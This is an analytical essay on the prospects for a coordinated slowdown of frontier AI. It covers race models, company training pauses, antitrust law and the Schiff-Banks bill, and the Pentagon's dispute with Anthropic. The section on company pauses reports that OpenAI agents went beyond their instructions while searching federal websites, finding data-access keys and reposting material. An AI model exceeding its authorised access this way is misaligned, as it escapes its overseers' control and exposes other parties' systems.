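In the example, a firm either pauses or continues, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats safety as a matter of degree. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI, and only one can win. Each team is randomly assigned a level of capability and chooses a level of safety. More safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A disaster that hurts everyone is more likely if the winner chose less safety. Teams may also dislike a rival's victory for its own sake, which the paper calls enmity.

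Adding teams usually raises the risk. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team can take precautions only in proportion to its lead over the runner-up, and that lead tends to be smaller with more teams. Going from two teams to five halves the average lead. But if each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters much more than cutting corners, more teams can make the outcome safer because the best of them is likely to be good enough to win without taking risks.

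The paper's more surprising result is that the risk of disaster rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, since a team that knows the race is close has a strong reason to take less care. This seems to count against proposals that AI companies publish measurements of their progress, but teams in the model cannot make agreements, so they can only use the information to race. If companies had an agreement to enforce, the same measurements would help to expose cheating and raise *p*. It could still be a mistake to publish them before negotiating an agreement.

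Some differences between real companies and those in the models make restraint easier. Real companies release new AI models every few months, so a firm that breaks an agreement can expect the others to abandon the agreement in the next round. They also bear some of the harm if their AI models attack someone, through lawsuits and lost customers. Reputation can matter too. In the second part of his essay, published on November 30, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage in which he writes that the other companies almost always became more interested in those practices. This is Amodei's own account, and reputation probably works better for spreading practices that are cheap to copy than for securing a pause.

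Other differences make restraint harder. A firm that is behind has reason to welcome a pause that binds only the leaders. The firms also disagree about the danger. An executive who thinks the risk is small may expect to do better if everyone races than if everyone pauses, and verification would not persuade that company to join a voluntary agreement. If recursive self-improvement gave one developer a lasting lead, the others might have no later chance to punish it for breaking an agreement.

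### What the companies did

OpenAI paused twice in three months. Axios reports that Altman said the July break-ins had forced the company to pause its own model training. In its disclosure, OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model involved. Several outside experts told Fortune that the incident might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company has pledged to halt development until it has better controls. OpenAI has not confirmed this, according to Nolan.

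The second pause came in September. On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case, agents found keys for accessing Education Department data, though they gathered only public information. In another, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Hours later OpenAI said it had paused training of its latest models and would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports both statements. The pause shows that a leading developer can stop a training program at short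 notice, but OpenAI left itself to decide when the safeguards were good enough. ABC News reports that the company also put off its stock market listing beyond 2026 while it continued its safety work.

Anthropic acted before an incident forced it to. In the November 30 essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how far it behaves as its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement in full. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That seems fair, since a company with a three-month lead would lose half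 of it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also said Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

Amodei announced the training delay eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, which raised $81 billion according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A developer that still needed to raise money might not have delayed training, so the decision is limited evidence of how AI companies respond to pressure from investors.

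Anthropic also began an experiment meant to slow recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend. Even two weeks would give researchers some time to study a new model before it starts working on its successor. But older models can continue the research during the wait, so the rule slows self-improvement only a little.

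The companies acted separately, each choosing its own timing and conditions, so these steps were not a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic's delay did not depend on anyone else stopping. The steps do weaken the claim that a company can never slow down alone. A company can evidently withstand pausing alone for several weeks, at least if it is near the front. No company has tried a pause long enough to solve a difficult safety problem, so it is unknown whether a company could withstand one.

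A new industry body could connect these separate efforts. In September, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were discussing one that would set common safety standards for the most powerful systems. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast Discussed Creating a New* (2026) relays this from a report by The Information, a technology news outlet. The body could set checkpoints for developers to pass as their models became more powerful. Meta and SpaceX, two of the five largest developers, were not in the talks and might remain outside the body. The companies had apparently not agreed on standards by the end of November, when OpenAI was still proposing what it called a starting point for them.

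### What OpenAI and Anthropic still disagree on

OpenAI published its proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on November 30, a few hours after Amodei's essay. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, defend building smarter AI but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

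Like Altman and Brockman, Amodei wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. But Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, says Amodei most wants to limit how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman most want to limit how much smarter than people it becomes. A speed limit would still let models eventually reach any level of ability, whereas a limit on intelligence would let developers go as fast as they liked until they reached it.

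They also disagree about measurement. OpenAI wants the industry to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Perplexity takes little computation and is hard to dispute, but companies can compare results only if they use the same text and the same calculation. It also doesn't directly measure whether a model can break into a computer or help someone make a weapon. Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down* (2026) reports that both companies share data on how fast their models are improving, but disagree on how to measure this and when to slow down.

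These details matter because an agreement needs a trigger, and companies that measure progress differently could disagree about whether it had been reached. The education technologist Stephen Downes dismissed OpenAI's principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits (Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). That is a little harsh, since a requirement to demonstrate safeguards could stop a company if someone else judged the demonstration. But a limit that can evolve restrains a company very little if the company decides when to change it.

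A foreign government trying to learn what Anthropic would accept could also find support for several different answers in the company's statements. In June, Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause. In November, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to slow down instead, and says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

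### Objections

The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, wrote of the July statement's signatories that "they could just stop." The companies cite the collective action problem in reply, which is a good answer to a demand for a long pause but a weaker excuse for doing nothing, as their own later pauses show. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement but still wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

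Critics also suspect that the leaders want rules to keep out competitors. Licensing and testing have fixed costs that a company with billions in revenue can absorb more easily than a start-up can. One commenter quoted by InfoQ accused Anthropic of seeking something like a federal bank charter and OpenAI of wanting a freeze before it ran out of money. But some of Amodei's positions are the opposite of what an incumbent seeking protection would normally want. He opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm, and wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than Congress does.

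A slowdown's effect on competition also depends on its design. A pause that binds only the leaders helps their rivals catch up, while a freeze on all companies keeps the leaders ahead. Tim Fist has suggested that rules should focus on frontier development and serious, irreversible harms, and should avoid disadvantaging companies that take safety seriously. Such rules would spare most start-ups, but not those trying to reach the frontier.

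The hardest objection concerns China. The Next Web reports that the economist Christian Catalini questioned whether Beijing would hold back just because American companies did. President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that it was leading China by a lot. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the companies' calls for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic".

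Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to hold China back, including controls on chips, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. On that estimate, the country could delay for six weeks, or perhaps a few months, without losing its lead, but not for several years. A longer slowdown would need China's participation. Dean Ball, who signed the July statement as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. But the companies cannot negotiate such an agreement themselves, and the US government had not adopted their goal.

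Meta's leadership rejects much of this assessment. On the day its chief scientist signed the July statement, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that controlling AI tightly would mean "abandoning our values". Days earlier, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others had backed a letter in favor of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The letter's supporters see openness as a path to safety because outsiders can examine the models and no small group of companies controls who may use them.

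Those advantages are real, especially for anyone who worries about concentrated power, but open-weight models still make a slowdown harder. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot take them back, and people anywhere can continue to improve the model while the companies pause. A short pause by the leading companies still gains time to prepare if open-weight models are far behind the frontier. If they are nearly level, the pause has little effect unless the developers of open-weight models join it. Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap.

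## The antitrust suit over the alleged slowdown agreement

On September 18, 2026, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. The heads of the leading AI companies had endorsed a slower pace six days earlier. Any coordinated slowdown faces the same legal problem, because American law forbids most agreements between competitors to produce less, and a good motive is usually no defense.

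### The subscribers' claim

The four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They argue that the companies coordinated mainly on September 12, through Amodei's essay and the public replies of Altman, Musk and Hassabis. They also argue that subscribers get less for their money if AI improves more slowly than it would under competition.

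The plaintiffs do not deny that AI is dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said it "could kill us all" if private agreements between for-profit companies controlled AI safety. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Objecting would have gained them little, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may lobby the government together, even for laws that would hurt their rivals. Amodei did this in part of his essay, where he asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The plaintiffs therefore have to show that the executives did more than lobby the government.

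### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts have long read this to prohibit only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must prove that separate firms made an agreement and that it restrained competition unreasonably. A company that decides on its own to slow down does not violate section 1.

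Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But some kinds of agreement are so likely to do harm that courts treat them as illegal "per se", without hearing any justification. The standard examples are fixing prices and restricting output, which includes limiting what competitors develop or sell. As Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, a coordinated pause has the form of an output restriction.

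The per se rule has exceptions. Felstead quotes *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn output limits per se. Yet the Court applied the rule of reason to the limits in that case, which were on televised college football, because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some things. It still ruled against the league. AI companies could not easily use this argument, since each can sell its models without agreeing with the others on anything. They would do better to compare a pause to the product safety standards that manufacturers often write together, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason.

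The companies might not be able to defend a pause on grounds of safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided, by passing the Act, that competition produces better results. A judge may consider whether an agreement helps or harms competition, but may not uphold it on the ground that competition in the industry is too dangerous.

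The companies' case for a pause is uncomfortably close to the engineers' case for their ban, since both rest on the claim that competition makes people careless. Felstead sees some merit in treating AI differently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies. A company could also argue that safety benefits competition because customers buy more AI when they trust it. That argument might work for a shared testing standard, but it is less convincing for a halt to training, which gives customers no new product to trust.

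### Weak points in the suit

The plaintiffs' biggest difficulty is proving an agreement. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required an antitrust complaint to contain facts that suggest a real agreement, not just companies behaving alike. The statements of September 12 set no speed, date or penalty. The later pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic also look like separate decisions, since neither depended on the other.

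Still, competitors can form an illegal agreement without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a theater chain sent eight film distributors a letter asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on cheaper theaters. Each distributor could see that the other seven had received the same letter. They largely went along, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that the distributors had discussed the plan with each other. Amodei's essay, which proposed common limits and won his rivals' approval within hours, somewhat resembles that letter. But the distributors carried out the plan, whereas the plaintiffs would still need evidence that the AI companies slowed down because of what they had said to each other. The talks between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic about a shared safety body are an obvious place to look for that evidence.

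Harm is also difficult to show. To collect damages, the subscribers must prove that they lost money or property, and they sued less than a week after the alleged deal. They would need to estimate how good ChatGPT or Claude would have become without the deal. An injunction is easier to get because it requires only a threatened loss. But a judge is unlikely to order a company to train models faster, so the plaintiffs could probably win, at most, an order to stop coordinating.

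No ruling in the slowdown case appears to have been publicly reported as of early December 2026. In a different case, ChatGPT users accused Microsoft of forcing OpenAI to use only its cloud services. Microsoft failed to move that case into private arbitration, but it persuaded the California federal judge to throw out the users' antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. That decision is a poor guide to the outcome here because it concerned a supplier and its customer rather than four rivals.

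A suit can affect what companies do even if it fails. Felstead writes that a company's chief lawyer must consider years of litigation, damages at three times the actual loss, and further suits from customers and state attorneys general. In a hypothetical case, 50 million people pay $20 a month, or $12 billion a year. If a court found that an illegal slowdown had made a year of service worth 5% less, the loss would be $600 million and the damages $1.8 billion. Each company in the agreement could be liable for the whole amount, including the losses of its rivals' customers.

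### Why a reliable pause looks like a conspiracy

Felstead applies this law to a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which he considers the most developed proposal for a coordinated pause. Under the plan, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it, and the other developers are told and pause work on similar models. Researchers investigate the dangerous ability and find ways to reduce the risk. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds the developers set beforehand.

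Alaga and Schuett describe several versions of the plan, and the legal risk depends on how firmly each one binds the companies. In the voluntary version, each company decides for itself whether to pause, under pressure from the public. This creates little antitrust risk because the companies have no agreement, but no company can count on the others to stop. In a second version, the companies sign a formal agreement to pause. They can rely on each other more, but they have promised to restrict supply, and a court could find that illegal per se.

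In the third version, each developer signs its own contract with a shared auditor, which runs the tests and decides when a pause begins. Felstead finds this easier to defend than a formal agreement because the developers promise nothing directly to each other. However, one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Each developer would also sign knowing that its rivals had signed similar contracts, much as the film distributors knew who else had received the letter.

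The features that would make a pause reliable are also evidence of an agreement. In the five-firm example, a pause needed both inspections and penalties to hold. To make breaches easier to detect, the companies have to report to each other and admit inspectors, which creates a record of what they agreed. To penalize a breach, they have to write down what counts as one. A vague understanding would be harder to prosecute but much easier to break.

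Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators a permanent place in each company probably avoids this problem as long as the evaluators only examine and report. If the same evaluators served several companies and could order all of them to stop, they would be the shared auditor described in the third version.

### Ways to make coordination lawful

Congress or the antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), could reduce the legal risk in several ways.

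| Measure | Who must act | Could it cover an agreed pause? | Protection from customers' suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to stop | Congress | Yes | Strong |
| Schiff-Banks bill | Congress | Yes, with prior notice | A defense that companies must prove |
| Wider research-venture law | Congress | Only if amended | Lower damages |
| Business review letter | Justice Department | Case by case | None |
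| New guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | Possibly | None |

Felstead considers a legal duty to stop the cleanest solution, but also the least likely in the near term. If a statute required developers to halt when a model crossed a specified threshold, companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring. A statute would also help an agreement between governments because it would bind companies that would refuse to join a pause, while an exemption only protects those that choose to join.

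A president's approval would not have the same effect as a law. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices, and held that the companies would not have been immune even if federal officials had known about the scheme and tacitly approved it. Around 1970 the State Department persuaded Japanese and European steelmakers to limit their exports to the United States, and in 1972 Consumers Union, a consumer group, sued. The group later dropped its antitrust claim, but Congress took the risk seriously enough to give participants in the arrangement temporary immunity in the Trade Act of 1974. If Washington reached an informal understanding with Beijing and asked American developers to follow it together, the developers could face similar suits unless Congress acted.

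The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already partly protects joint research, joint production and standard setting. Courts must judge these ventures under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of them face single rather than triple damages. But the Act largely excludes agreements that restrict what members sell or research on their own, so Congress would have to amend it to cover a pause. Its notification process also suits formal ventures, while Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues that AI safety work often moves too fast for formal contracts. Even if Congress amended the Act, companies would still have to defend a pause under the rule of reason, the standard under which the engineers lost their case.

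Advocates of an exemption prefer the cybersecurity precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that companies were reluctant to warn competitors about cyberattacks because their lawyers feared antitrust claims. The agencies announced that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing. Their statement could not stop private or state suits, and in 2015 Congress passed an exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. The 2015 law does not cover most of the new AI risks. It also dealt mainly with warnings and technical help, which threaten competition much less than an agreement to withhold products does.

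### The Schiff-Banks bill

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill modeled on the 2015 law. It would let companies share information and help each other in good faith to deal with defined AI security risks. It would also protect a coordinated slowdown by letting them make agreements to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI.

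The bill covers dangers such as weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure and AI that people can no longer oversee or shut down. It also covers theft or misuse of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. AI that improves itself is covered if the self-improvement creates a substantial risk of one of these harms, so companies could use the exemption for the kind of pause that Anthropic proposed in June.

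Before starting a joint delay, the companies would have to send the Justice Department a written notice naming the risk and describing the restriction, but they would not need to wait for permission. The notice would be secret, so customers and foreign governments might not learn of a pause unless the companies announced it. That is a drawback for a risk-reduction agreement because other countries would want evidence that American developers had stopped.

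If someone sued, the companies would have to prove in court that they had acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing a covered risk. "Exclusive" here means that any other purpose played only an insubstantial part. This could be hard to prove, because a pause may also save a company billions of dollars in computing costs, and a plaintiff would point that out. The companies would probably also have to hand over internal documents first. The exemption would therefore reduce the fear of lawsuits but not remove it.

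The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop a pause that was likely to increase the covered risks overall. Since those risks include dangerous AI development by China, an administration that opposed a slowdown could argue that the pause would help China catch up. The department would have to persuade a judge, but the companies could not count on the exemption if the government opposed them. The bill also does not change foreign competition law, such as the European Union's, which can apply to agreements between American firms that affect European customers.

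On July 13, Schiff and Banks filed an earlier version of the bill as an amendment to the annual defense bill (Congressional Record, July 13, 2026). It protected exchanges of information for coordinating a delay, while the later bill protects the agreement itself. Under the earlier version, a company could have been free to discuss a pause but not to commit to one. *Senators sought AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. Congress had not enacted an exemption when the subscribers sued.

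The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presents the bill as a defense against Chinese espionage rather than a way to slow AI down, and its summary of the main provisions does not mention agreed delays. Google endorsed the bill, as did groups as different as the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The release also claims that the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts. In the bill, that prohibition applies only to the clause on sharing information, not to the clause on joint delays. A price-fixing deal would still fail the test of exclusive purpose, but some of the bill's supporters may not have noticed how much the delay clause allows.

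### Help from the agencies

The Justice Department and the FTC could act without Congress. A company can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the agreement. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Just Security objects that these reviews often take months, which is too slow if researchers have just discovered that a dangerous flaw affects several companies' models. The delay matters less for a planned slowdown, because the companies have been discussing one since at least June.

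The agencies could also write general guidelines. They withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 without replacing them, and in 2026 they opened a public inquiry into new ones. Several organizations, including the research institute RAND and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, asked them to cover AI security. Felstead wants the guidelines to explain when a court should judge a pause under the rule of reason rather than treat it as illegal per se. The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security by early August. Guidelines can influence judges, but they would not have prevented the September lawsuit, because the plaintiffs are private citizens.

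### The argument over an exemption

Supporters of an exemption say fear of antitrust law already prevents useful cooperation. Their best example is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale, and each company sees only part of the evidence. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, testified that its members have been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. They have not discussed how to counter it, "given existing antitrust concerns".

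Just Security, which quotes this testimony, gives another example. Several companies might want to give the government more than 30 days to examine a new model before release, but each fears losing customers if it waits alone. They could agree to wait together, but that agreement might be an illegal output restriction. The article is advocacy, since its writers work with the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors. Companies may also use antitrust law as an excuse for not helping competitors, and the article concedes that rivalry is part of the reason they do not cooperate. Still, they seem to have little reason to invent legal fears about distillation, which costs all of them money.

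The Trump administration has been much more receptive to cooperation against China than to a slowdown. In April 2026 it promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. By October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and the administration dismissed this as "moat-digging" (business slang for protecting a company from competitors), according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, had already questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions.

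This suspicion has a real basis. The leading developers spend enormous sums to keep up with each other, and a joint slowdown would let all of them spend less while still charging for their existing models, which is how an ordinary cartel makes money. But Ferguson's complaint is less persuasive, because a company that believes AI is moving too fast could prefer regulation and still want an exemption that lets it coordinate until Congress passes a law.

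Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also reject the companies' request, calling it "a ruse", and propose a way to organize safety talks without waiting for new leadership in Washington. Their objection is a good reply to Amodei's request for a waiver to hold conversations, since competitors may already discuss much about safety if they avoid prices and product plans. It is a weaker reply to calls for a binding pause.

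Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred regulation, arguing that the major developers had already shown that safety does not drive their decisions. Several feared that Congress would write a bad exemption that would soon be outdated, though at least one thought explicit coordination needed either an exemption or guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby and does not name the experts, so the survey is better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is among specialists.

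Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation, which puts him closer to the experts than to Amodei. He is right that companies can do a great deal without either, such as admitting evaluators, publishing their safety thresholds, delaying their own models and lobbying together for a law. But a company cannot safely promise a competitor that it will stop training if the competitor does too, and the pause Anthropic proposed in June depends on that promise.

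## Federal testing, release restrictions and frontier AI laws

A law that required developers to stop development would protect them from antitrust suits, but Congress has not passed one. The federal government therefore influences AI companies through contracts, voluntary arrangements and powers that Congress created for other purposes. The Pentagon used or threatened several of these against Anthropic in early 2026 to try to remove safety limits.

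### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning attacks by weapons that no human controls. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions. It argued that Claude could not reliably run autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California recounts these talks in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

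On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive military systems because an adversary might sabotage them through its products. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile because they implied that the company was both dangerous and indispensable.

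Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense. Amazon and Google are military contractors and supply much of Anthropic's computing power, so full enforcement could have cut the company off from the hardware it runs on.

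OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon that day. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the contract allows the use of its models for "all lawful purposes". It bars their use to direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. On March 2 the two sides added a clause against intentional surveillance of Americans.

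Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". OpenAI's contract has weaker wording on weapons than Anthropic's ban, but OpenAI kept more technical control. Its models run only in the cloud, behind filters it operates, and OpenAI staff with security clearances help oversee their use. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. A strict promise that nobody can check may be less useful than a looser one the supplier can monitor, and the same is true of promises between governments.

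### How competition affected the bargaining

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from", and the Pentagon soon made a deal with OpenAI. On May 1 it announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). The eight included Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, but not Anthropic. The Pentagon said that using several vendors would keep it from depending on any one of them.

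Employees of Google and OpenAI had tried to prevent this outcome with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their companies to refuse the same two uses that Anthropic had refused. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that the total eventually reached nearly a thousand. The signatories argued that the Pentagon's strategy worked only if each company feared that another would give in.

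The letter described the problem well but could not solve it. Altman told his staff that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, then signed a contract that the Pentagon could accept. A pact among the companies might have held out longer, but it would also have been legally dangerous. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to take court-appointed cases until the city paid them more. A joint refusal to sell AI to the Pentagon except on agreed terms could look similar.

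Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth at most about 1% a year of its revenue run rate at the end of 2025. The designation did far more damage, costing the company billions of dollars in lost business by its own account. Anthropic regained some bargaining power by building Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability that the government wanted. It announced Mythos in April, and according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began using it that month.

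The dispute suggests that having several suppliers makes it easier for the government to obtain an AI service but harder to get companies to hold back. The Pentagon needed only one willing company to get AI for classified work without Anthropic's conditions, whereas keeping a dangerous kind of model off the market would require every company able to build one to comply.

The courts have not settled how far the government may go in punishing a supplier. On August 27 Lin ruled that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down the designation and blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and on September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold that designation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of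 Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's argument that overly constrained models might shut down during military operations.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely. Even Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. A future administration could therefore refuse to buy from developers that reject an international safety standard, but it is unclear what stronger measures it could lawfully take against them.

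### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Mythos had shown that a commercial model could be a security problem, and the administration responded by offering to test models for dangerous abilities before their public release. An earlier draft of the executive order had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The order Trump signed, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), made participation voluntary.

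Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities. The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer a single day of access and still take part.

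The threshold depends on cyber abilities, so an unusual ability to help design a pathogen would not by itself make a model covered. An older program partly fills this gap. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with major developers to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). These agreements are also voluntary. Amodei argued that the order should go further and require tests that also cover loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reports that he also wanted a legal power to block or reverse the release of models that failed.

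The order creates no such power. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing AI. If a president promised another government to keep a certain kind of model off the market, the order would help keep that promise only if the developers agreed.

### The unpublished framework

The White House had a framework for carrying out the order by the end of July. On August 4, its staff presented the framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, but did not publish it. Only participating companies receive the details, so American allies and outside researchers have to guess at them, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

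Most of what is known about the framework comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. It covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that nobody clearly defined "state-of-the-art". Several officials conduct the review, not one agency, and they asked for models as close to launch as possible, according to Fortune (2026). Testing just before launch is a sensible way to check what customers will use, but it comes too late for dangers that arise inside a company. For example, one of the models in OpenAI's July break-ins was an unreleased research model.

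Open-weight models are exempt. Fortune reports that smaller developers that publish their weights do not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. The exemption also covers Chinese open-weight models, although these worry Washington most. This may be partly practical, since a Chinese developer has little reason to show the NSA an unreleased model. But it means an American company selling a closed model faces more scrutiny than a Chinese competitor giving away a similar one. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told the companies they were considering including open-weight models.

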